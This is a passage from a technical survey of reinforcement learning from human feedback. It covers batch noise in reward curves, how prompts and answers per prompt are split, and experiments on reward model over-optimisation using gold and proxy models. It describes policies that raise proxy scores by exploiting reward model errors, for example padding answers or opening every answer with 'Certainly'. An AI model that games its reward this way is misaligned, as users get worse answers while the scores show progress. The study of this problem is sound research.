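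Sampling noise matters little when the gain is large. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the share of correct answers in one run rose from 0.071 at the first step to 0.413 at step 50. With 128 prompts per batch, the standard error of that share is at most about 0.04, so the rise is about eight times the standard error. A gain that large is visible without smoothing, but a weak reward model may produce a gain too small to see through the noise.

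### Why a small training set can make the curve smoother

The formula assumes a very large training set. If the set has only N prompts and a batch never contains the same prompt twice, the first term shrinks:

variance of the batch average = (T²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1) + S²/(nm)

When the batch is the whole set, n equals N and the first term vanishes. Every step then averages over the same prompts, so the choice of prompts adds no noise to the curve. For a set of 8 prompts, all used at every step with one answer each, the standard error is 0.18 instead of 0.40. For a set of 16 with 8 in each batch, it is 0.31. A small set doesn't by itself make the curve noisy, but it may seem to because people with few prompts often use small batches too.

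Many training programs shuffle the prompts and use each one once before starting again. If the batches divide the set evenly, averaging the curve over each complete pass removes the effect of differences between prompts, even when the batches are small. With 160 prompts in batches of 8, a pass takes 20 steps. With 17,000 prompts in batches of 128, a pass takes so long that the policy may change a good deal before it ends.

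A small set of prompts makes the reward curve less representative. The prompts may be unusually easy or hard for the policy, which shifts the whole curve up or down. Because the policy trains on the same prompts repeatedly, it can also learn things that help only with those prompts, and the curve then rises faster than the score on new prompts. A small set therefore tends to make progress look better than it is. It can also flatten the curve indirectly, if it happens to contain only prompts for which all the policy's answers score about the same.

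### Scoring the same prompts again

When the policy answers the same evaluation prompts at two points in training, the differences between prompts cancel and only the randomness of the answers remains:

variance of the measured change = 2S²/(nm)

With 128 fixed prompts and one answer to each, the standard error of the change is 0.06, compared with 0.14 for two batches of different prompts. Eight answers to each prompt reduce it to 0.02, so a true gain of 0.2 is about nine standard errors. Extra answers help much more here than in the training batches, because fixing the prompts removes the noise from differences between prompts, which extra answers can't reduce.

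This standard error applies only to the gain on those 128 prompts. Training may help with some kinds of prompt more than others, so the standard error for the gain on prompts in general has to include that variation. If the true gains vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error with eight answers per prompt rises from 0.02 to about 0.03.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, describes a run that trained the policy on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The report plots the ordinary training reward alongside the reward model's score on a fixed set of prompts from a separate benchmark, measured every five steps. The policy never trains on the benchmark prompts, so the second curve can also show whether the improvement carries over to other prompts.

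### More prompts or more answers to each

The policy updates are noisy, as well as the reward curve. How a batch is divided between prompts and answers per prompt affects both kinds of noise in a similar way.

Suppose that the budget for one step is B answers, divided into m answers for each of B/m prompts. The update averages the contributions of all B answers. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, prove that

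variance of the gradient estimate = W/B + m × V/B

W is the variance of the contributions of different answers to one prompt, and V is the variance between the average contributions of different prompts. The formula is the same as the one for batch noise, with contributions to the gradient in place of scores. For a fixed number of answers, W/B stays the same however they are divided among prompts, but the other term grows with m, so the variance is lowest with one answer per prompt. A second answer to the same prompt adds less new information than an answer to a new prompt, because it partly repeats the first.

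The effect depends on the ratio of V to W. If V is 5 per cent of W, going from one answer per prompt to eight raises the variance by a third. If V equals W, the same change makes the variance 4.5 times as large.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with programs checking the answers. They compared one answer per prompt with eight, keeping the total number of answers the same. Eight answers per prompt gave a higher variance at each of the 20 training steps, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several subjects than when they were all mathematics. The researchers estimated the variance from the optimiser's running averages, because measuring it directly would be impractical for a model of that size.

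The proof assumes that the baseline is fixed before the answers are sampled. The experiment used each prompt's known success rate as the baseline. In GRPO and RLOO that rate is unknown, so the baseline is estimated from the group of answers sampled for the same prompt, which requires at least two answers per prompt.

For RLOO, a rough calculation shows how the two effects balance. When the scores carry only a weak signal, estimating the baseline from the other m − 1 answers multiplies W by about m/(m − 1), so the variance is approximately

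(1/B) × [W × m/(m − 1) + m × V]

This is smallest at m = 1 + √(W/V). The best group size is two answers when V equals W, five or six when V is 5 per cent of W, and eleven when V is 1 per cent of W. A run on very mixed prompts should therefore use smaller groups than a run on similar ones.

The results from full training runs fit this fairly well. Choi and colleagues trained two models on problems from six subjects, using RLOO with two answers per prompt and DAPO with eight. Both algorithms used the same number of answers per step. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, RLOO scored 56.4 and DAPO 56.8 on one model, and RLOO scored 48.3 and DAPO 48.0 on the other. When the researchers trained only on instruction-following, DAPO did better on both models they tried, by 2.4 and 1.2 points. But the two algorithms differ in more than the number of answers per prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the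 effect of that number.

PPO can work with a single answer per prompt because its critic supplies the baseline. In the same paper, this setup raised a model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 25.8 to 49.3. If the critic is poor, though, sampling several answers per prompt may be worth the extra compute.

Reducing variance is only one goal when dividing a batch between prompts and answers. If most answers to a hard problem fail, a small group of answers will often contain no success, so *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets a minimum number of answers for every prompt. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) looked for the division of a fixed batch that gave the best final performance. On an easier set of problems, the best division shifted towards fewer prompts with more answers each as training got longer, while on a harder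 set it depended strongly on the stage of training.

The best number of answers per prompt also depends on compute. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical analysis, strongly favours more prompts when every answer takes the same compute. In practice, software can process a prompt once and reuse the result for further answers, so those answers take less compute. The best number of answers per prompt then grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio of the compute for processing a prompt to the compute for writing an answer. If that ratio rises eightfold, the best number of answers rises fourfold.

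Hou and colleagues had earlier tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 answers per prompt and found that PPO generally did better with more, with most of the improvement coming between 1 and 4. On AlignBench, a test of how well a model responds to Chinese users, performance dropped significantly at 16. However, they enlarged the batch in proportion to the number of answers, so the run with 16 generated 16 times as much text per step as the run with one. The results therefore show that extra answers can help when the number of prompts stays the same, but not that they help more than extra prompts would.

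### Learning from a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem with a checkable answer. They copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and used GRPO with eight answers per copy. The model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same result.

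Training with PPO on one problem also raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, from 17.6 to 33.8 per cent. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 35.4 per cent.

Such a run has a smooth curve because there are no differences between prompts to add noise, and each point averages 1,024 answers, so the standard error of the success rate is at most 0.016. The curve also stops being informative very early. Before step 100, the policy was already solving its training problem almost every time, but when it was trained on one of the problems, its average on the six benchmarks rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Someone watching only the training reward would have seen a flat line near the maximum and might have stopped the run.

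The policy did eventually overfit. By step 1,860 of a run on a problem about wind pressure on a sail, its answers to that problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish. Its answers to the test problems were still readable, and it scored 74 per cent on MATH500.

Much of this improvement probably had little to do with the content of the problem. The model could already do nearly all of the sail problem before training, and for some problems most of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Wang and colleagues also trained the model without rewarding correct answers, using only a loss term that encourages varied output, and its MATH500 score still rose to 63.4 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, gained far less. Its average on the six benchmarks rose from 17.5 to 19.0 per cent when trained on one problem and to 19.8 per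 cent when trained on 1,209.

These experiments show that a policy can learn from a tiny training set, but they are weaker evidence about training with a learned reward model. A checking program's score has a maximum, so once the policy solves the problem it has little left to gain. A reward model's score usually has no maximum, so a policy that answers one prompt thousands of times could keep raising its score by finding the reward model's mistakes on that prompt.

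Training prompts can also be too uniform in their wording. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, used PPO to train small models to carry out household tasks in a text-based game. The situations varied, but every description followed the same template. Two of the models went from success rates of at most 45 per cent to more than 90 per cent with that template, but performance dropped markedly when the researchers gave the same information in another order or format. The game gave an accurate reward, so a better reward model would not have prevented this. Wang's mathematics model may have generalised so much better because it mostly had to use skills it already had, whereas these models had to learn how an unfamiliar environment worked.

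### Adding thousands or millions of prompts

At the other extreme, Hou and colleagues used PPO and a learned reward model to train a 9-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts they had collected. The reward rose steadily throughout. Scores on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first, then only slightly. They concluded that policy training needs a moderate number of good prompts, while reward model training benefits from as many varied prompts as possible. But the number of prompts seen and the number of updates rise together during such a run, so the scores may have levelled off because of long training against an imperfect reward model. The same might have happened with fewer prompts.

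In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison at ByteDance. They had one million prompts and added five million more. The reward came partly from programs that check answers and partly from a generative reward model, a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer. After PPO on all six million prompts, a model of about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 on ByteDance's general test set, the same as after PPO on the original million. With six million prompts, performance peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

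The policy may not have been trained on most of the new prompts by then, since covering six million prompts in 3,500 steps takes batches of about 1,700. If the batches were smaller, the extra prompts mainly changed the mix of prompts in training.

The problem was the mix of prompts. The generative reward model scored answers from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant as good as the reference, and about 90 per cent of the new prompts got scores above 0.5. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer. These faults were more common and more serious at higher scores.

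Shen and colleagues then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, about half a million, and added them to the original million. For the first 2,000 steps, the policy did about as well as one trained on the original prompts alone. It then kept improving until step 4,000, while the other policy levelled off. On a model of about 150 billion parameters, the selection raised the score on a harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Keeping the lowest-scoring 20 or 50 per cent instead made the results noticeably worse. The low-scoring prompts may be ones on which the reward model is harder to fool, or they may simply be harder and give the policy more to learn, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

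Other work also suggests that the choice of prompts matters more than their number. *Rufus-Air* found that training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, including coding. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used PPO to train one starting model against 17 different reward models. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had been trained on a different collection of prompts from the one used for PPO. Adding prompts from a new source can therefore lead the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores less reliably.

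A clean test of the effect of the number of prompts would run PPO against one learned reward model and vary only how many distinct prompts it uses, keeping their source, the batch size and the number of updates the same. No published experiment seems to do this. *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF* (2024) comes closest, comparing PPO on 6,587 logic prompts with PPO on 20,000, both mixed with prompts from another dataset. But each run made one pass through its prompts, so the run with more prompts also had more updates, which could explain any difference in the results.

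## Experiments with a simulated judge: when the score rises and quality falls

Shen and colleagues read their model's answers and found that many high-scoring ones were poor. Reading answers is practical for one model at one point in training, but not for hundreds of points across dozens of runs. Most controlled experiments on over-optimisation therefore replace the human reader with a second, much larger reward model. Researchers can then plot the larger model's score (the gold reward) beside the score used in training (the proxy reward) and see where the two diverge.

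### Why a large reward model replaces human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model trained on real human comparisons, called the gold model, stands in for human judges. It scores pairs of answers from the starting policy and labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. A smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Because the gold model produced every label, its score counts as the truth in the experiment.

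Researchers use a simulated judge mainly because human judgements are expensive. If a trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's 52 per cent of the time, it takes about 2,500 human judgements for that result to be two standard errors from an even split. One curve may need 20 such measurements, and Gao and colleagues wanted curves for many sizes of reward model and dataset.

However, the design can reveal only the proxy's mistakes in copying the gold model, not the gold model's own mistakes about what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their appendix happens to contain an example, in which a small proxy picked the best of n answers a model gave to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it picked a description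 of a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model wrongly scored higher than the sponge, at 0.55.

The gold model and the proxy may also make the same mistakes, since Gao and colleagues built both on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the gold reward rises with the proxy reward, and the experiment shows an improvement that people would not see.

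A simulated judge can also be too consistent. Gao's gold model is perfectly consistent, whereas *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a simulator of human feedback, found over-optimisation after training on human labels and on labels from a varied group of simulated annotators with random errors added, but not after training on plain GPT-4 labels. Inconsistent labels can't be the whole cause, because Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation without them. But an experiment with a very consistent judge may make over-optimisation look milder than it would be with people.

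### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept 10 per cent of these for testing. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. PPO had no KL penalty except in one set of experiments. After the runs, they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

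As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the gold reward well. Both use d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and have to be fitted to the data. A larger a means the gold reward climbs faster, and a larger b means it peaks sooner. Under PPO, a was nearly the same for every size of proxy, so proxy size affected the gold reward almost entirely through b, which was smaller for larger proxies.

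The PPO formula gives the best point at which to stop. The slope of the gold reward is

a − b × log d − b

Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

At that point, a − b × log d equals b, so the height of the peak is b × d. The gold reward returns to its starting level when log d = a/b. This distance is e times the distance at the peak, so the KL distance is about 7.4 times as large.

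The table uses illustrative values, not fitted ones, with a = 1 in both rows.

| b | KL distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL distance at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 nats | 1.8 | 148 nats |
| 0.6 | 3.8 nats | 1.2 | 28 nats |

With the weaker reward model (b = 0.6), the policy's peak improvement is about a third smaller and comes at less than a fifth of the KL distance. At 28 nats, a policy trained on the weaker model has lost everything it gained, while one trained on the stronger model is still close to its best.

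These distances roughly correspond to training time. Without a KL penalty, the KL distance in Gao's PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. After a bend near the start, the proxy reward rose roughly linearly with d. The reward curve in such a run is therefore close to a straight upward line, and it doesn't show the step at which quality began to fall.

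The best-of-n formula has passed a stricter test than the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for the first steps of a run, when engineers often ask whether the policy is learning at all. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

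KL distances also aren't comparable between the two methods. PPO needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy rewards, the gold rewards were much more alike, though PPO's peaked higher.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

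### Reward models near chance

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, whatever their size, and optimising against them barely improved the gold reward. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. With 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686, roughly what a reward model would get if it ranked 56 per cent of pairs correctly with equal confidence in every ranking. With 8,000 comparisons the loss was 0.655, which corresponds to about 64 per cent.

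Gao and colleagues tested whether the reward models trained on small datasets did poorly only because they had too few training steps. They trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times, which takes as many steps as training on 8,000 once. The loss fell only to 0.684, and the gold reward after optimisation didn't change. Weak reward models of this kind need new comparisons rather than more training on the old ones.

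The exact threshold may not apply elsewhere. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past it, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues suspected that their set-up might be responsible. They also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, whose accuracy was near chance, but left them out because their results did not follow the trend. The fitted formulas therefore don't cover the weakest reward models, which people most often blame for a flat curve.

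Even with a weak reward model, the proxy reward usually went up. Gao and colleagues report that it rose roughly linearly with d, with occasional outliers among the smallest reward models and datasets. Coste and colleagues, who repeated the design with openly available models, also report that optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises its score. A policy can raise a score even if the score does not track quality. For example, if a nearly random reward model favours answers that begin with "Certainly", the policy can learn to begin every answer that way.

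Gao's set-up made such a rise easier than it would be in many real runs, because it had no KL penalty to hold the policy back when the score gaps were small. Gao and colleagues also expected the overall scale of the scores to have little effect on PPO, since the Adam optimiser largely cancels it.

Their published curves can't be compared directly with a training log, either, because after the experiments they multiplied each proxy's scores by the factor that best fitted the gold model's preferences on held-out pairs. For a reward model that has learned nothing useful, that factor is close to zero, so its rescaled curve would look flat even if the raw score had climbed steeply.

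A slow rise in reward doesn't show that the reward model is weak. Coste and colleagues normally ran PPO for 3,000 steps, but they ran it for 6,000 with their largest reward models because the policy improved more slowly against them.

### Noise can waste a gain but not reverse it

Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues separate several ways in which this can happen. The simplest is noise. Suppose that the proxy reward of an answer is X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves. Choosing answers with high proxy rewards then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. The share of the proxy gain that is real is

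Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts X from X + Z. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the slope is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, so when the proxy reward rises by 2, the gold reward rises by 0.2 on the same scale.

The same assumptions link this share to the accuracy of the reward model. The chance that it ranks two answers correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(√share)/π, which gives the following values:

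| Noise variance relative to signal | Share of the proxy gain that is real | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 3 times | 25 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 9 times | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 99 times | 1 per cent | 53 per cent |

At an accuracy of 60 per cent, nine tenths of the rise in the reward curve would not reflect any real improvement in quality. At 56 per cent, which is roughly equivalent to Gao's 2,000 comparisons, that share would be about 96 per cent.

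Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always goes with a higher expected gold reward, if only slightly. The gold reward did fall in the experiments, so something else must have caused it. One possible cause is that very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. The highest scores would then belong mostly to answers with huge errors, and the average quality of those answers could fall back towards that of ordinary ones.

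Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. Suppose the starting policy's answers are 50 to 200 words long, and the longer ones are usually better because they explain more. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Training then pushes the policy towards 600-word answers, where the extra length is only padding, but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues had seen trained policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better, much like the uniformly long answers that Zheng and colleagues reported.

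Gao and colleagues think that noise lowers a, the initial rate of improvement, relative to the slope of the proxy reward, and that unfamiliar answers account for most of b, which eventually makes the gold reward fall. The formulas fit the curves whether or not this explanation is right, and the experiments don't test it separately. The experiments also don't cover a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model, because the researchers considered their models too weak to do so.

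### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation, but in Gao's experiments it had the same effect on the gold reward as ending the run sooner. A heavier penalty made the policy settle at a shorter KL distance. At any given distance, a penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two.

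Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also couldn't explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

Coste and colleagues found that a large enough penalty did prevent over-optimisation. They trained single reward models on data with a quarter of the labels deliberately reversed. A penalty weight of 0.2 removed the decline in gold reward, but the final gold reward was considerably lower than with a lighter penalty. This is compatible with Gao's result if the heavy penalty stopped the policy well before its peak. (With several reward models combined cautiously, a weight of 0.01 was enough.)

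Gao's PPO formula also shows how much it costs to stop at the wrong point. If the policy stops at c times the best value of d, it keeps a fraction

c × (1 − log c)

of the peak gold reward, whatever a and b are. Stopping at half the best d, which is a quarter of the best KL distance, keeps 85 per cent of the gain. Continuing to twice the best d keeps only 61 per cent. If the position of the peak is uncertain, it is therefore safer to stop too early than too late by the same factor.

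### How much training a set of comparisons can support

Gao's formulas describe what happens to a given reward model but don't predict how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that includes both the number of comparisons and the KL distance:

gain in gold reward ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

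Here s is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the KL distance the policy may move, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The limit is the lower of two separate bounds. The first is that if gold rewards follow a bell curve, a policy that moves K nats can't raise its average gold reward by more than s × √(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The second comes from the number of comparisons. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. A policy that always picked the best of those would gain only about s × √(2 × log(2pM)), because the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with more draws.

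If s = 1 and p = 0.01, then with 2,000 comparisons log(1 + 2pM) is 3.7, so the gain can't exceed 2.7, and moving the policy further than 3.7 nats doesn't raise that ceiling. With 200,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising at 8.3 nats, where it is 4.1. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only about half. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can support a gain of the same order as the ceiling.

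The proof assumes that the gold reward of each answer is independent of the others, so learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about any answer outside the data. People train real reward models because such knowledge does carry over. For example, a model that has learned to prefer one clear explanation can recognise another. The ceiling therefore can't be applied literally to a real run. It also levels off instead of falling, so it doesn't explain why quality declines.

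Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80 per cent for a curve based on √M and 57 per cent for a straight line in M.

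The data don't fully settle the shape of the curve. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, at 99.0 per cent. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies and error-free labels. When random errors changed about a third of the gold model's labels, the √(log M) curve accounted for only 95 to 96 per cent.

Gao's threshold near 2,000 comparisons doesn't stand out in these results. For the smallest proxy, a √(log M) curve accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation. It would have accounted for about 96 per cent if that proxy's models below the threshold had gained nothing and the others had improved steadily. Newer pretrained models may need fewer comparisons before they start to learn preferences.

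Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the variety of prompts, which also helped Hou's reward models.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and policy tilting in this study, rather than training a policy with PPO. Policy tilting weights 8,192 sampled answers by an exponential of their scores to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. The results therefore show how good a policy a reward model could support, but not whether PPO would find that policy or stall before reaching it.

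### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy doesn't generate answers for a reward model to score during training. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model.

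In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. Models trained with a loose KL constraint often performed best after only a quarter of the data, and the smallest model began to decline almost immediately.

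Gao's PPO formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and two annotators disagree about which of the first two is better. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability. Each could have a probability of one half, or both could have almost none, with the rest going to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real language has vastly more unjudged answers, and training can move probability onto them without increasing the loss.

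The training loss was also a poor guide to quality, as Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between it and the win rate among models of the same size. An engineer who switches from PPO to DPO to avoid an unreliable reward curve will still need to judge the answers separately.

### Repeating the cycle with fresh comparisons

If quality falls because the policy has moved to unfamiliar answers, the obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of those answers and train a new reward model. Gao's formula predicts how much this could help. Suppose that the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. One round contributes (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), so k rounds give

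d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With k rounds, the gold reward is b × d × log k higher than with one. The second round adds 0.69 × b × d, the third 0.41 × b × d and the fourth 0.29 × b × d, so each round helps less than the one before. More rounds don't change a, so they can't recover the gain lost to noise. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

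*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of PPO with a simulated judge. The judge, or gold model, had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and most of the proxies 70 million. In each round, the gold model compared the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new proxy. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, but the improvement faded after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances.

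The best method trained each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original fine-tuned version. Some of the benefit came from having more data, because the pooled set grew from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 also did clearly better in the fourth round than in the first, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same. The fading gains are consistent with Gao's formula but don't confirm it, because his calculation requires the distances to add up, and they don't when the policy restarts each round.

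Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse. These policies over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long training, which had left too little variety in the policies' answers. Such a policy has low reward variance, so it can learn little even from a better reward model. The reward curve in a later round may therefore be flat because of over-optimisation in an earlier one.

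## Experiments that vary the quality of the reward

Gao and colleagues weakened their reward models by making them smaller or by training them on fewer comparisons. Either change can both lower a reward model's accuracy and narrow its score gaps, so their results don't show which of these effects limits the policy. Later researchers tried to separate the two effects. Some trained one policy against several reward models that differed in accuracy and reward variance. Others took a program that grades answers correctly and introduced errors at a known rate.

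### One policy and six reward models

Razin and colleagues tested their theorem about low reward variance by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, to provide the gold reward. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and ranked answers. They used four-fifths of the prompts to train the reward models and the rest to train the policy.

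Five of the reward models differed only in the answers they were trained on. The first learned only from pairs of answers that the starting policy had written, and the fifth only from pairs in UltraFeedback, which the policy had not written. The other three learned from a mixture. Razin and colleagues created the sixth model artificially by shrinking the differences between the gold scores without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but had low reward variance. The variances below are all on the same scale.

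| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one pass through the prompts, the proxy reward had risen most with the first reward model and least with the sixth, matching the order of their variances. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.834 with the gain in gold reward. On-policy accuracy correlated negatively with both gains (−0.762 and −0.283), mostly because the artificial model was perfectly accurate but led to slow learning.

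Without that artificial model, the experiment could not separate variance from accuracy. Among the five trained models, on-policy accuracy falls as variance falls, so it predicts the order of the proxy gains equally well. The correlations also come from only six reward models. If these were independent draws from a larger population, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.834 would run from about 0.07 to 0.98. However, Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern with a smaller policy, with a different fine-tuning dataset and with a different gold model.

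High reward variance is an advantage only early in training. During the first couple of passes, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance.

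### How spread and accuracy combine

A simple model of learning shows why variance predicts the proxy reward so much better than the gold reward. Suppose that training changes the probability of each answer at a rate equal to that probability times the answer's advantage. Then the averages begin to rise at these rates:

proxy reward: (standard deviation of proxy scores)²

gold reward: correlation × (standard deviation of proxy scores) × (standard deviation of gold scores)

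The correlation is between the proxy and gold scores of the policy's answers to a prompt. The proxy reward's initial slope equals the reward variance regardless of accuracy, while the gold reward's slope depends on both variance and accuracy.

If scores are normally distributed, the first reward model's on-policy accuracy of 0.660 corresponds to a correlation of 0.48 with the gold reward, and the fifth's accuracy of 0.587 corresponds to 0.27. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation of that model's proxy scores gives 0.38 for the first and 0.15 for the fifth. The first should therefore raise the gold reward about 2.5 times as fast, more because of its higher accuracy than its larger standard deviation.

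The simple model only partly predicts the order of the gold gains. In the order reconstructed from the published rank correlations, the reward model trained on 50 per cent on-policy pairs came first, followed by those trained on 75, 100 and 25 per cent, then the artificial model, and last the one with no on-policy pairs. The simple model would have put the 100 per cent model first and the artificial one third. It also wrongly predicts that the policy should learn faster from the gold reward than from any of the proxies from the start. The 100 per cent model may have missed first place because the policy's answers change during training, so a reward model that has seen only the starting policy's answers soon has to score unfamiliar ones. That model was also the least accurate on the UltraFeedback answers.

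### The steepest curve came from an inaccurate reward model

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families against four public reward models. They chose reward models with a wide range of scores on RewardBench, a leaderboard that measures accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs. The scores ranged from 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B to 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B.

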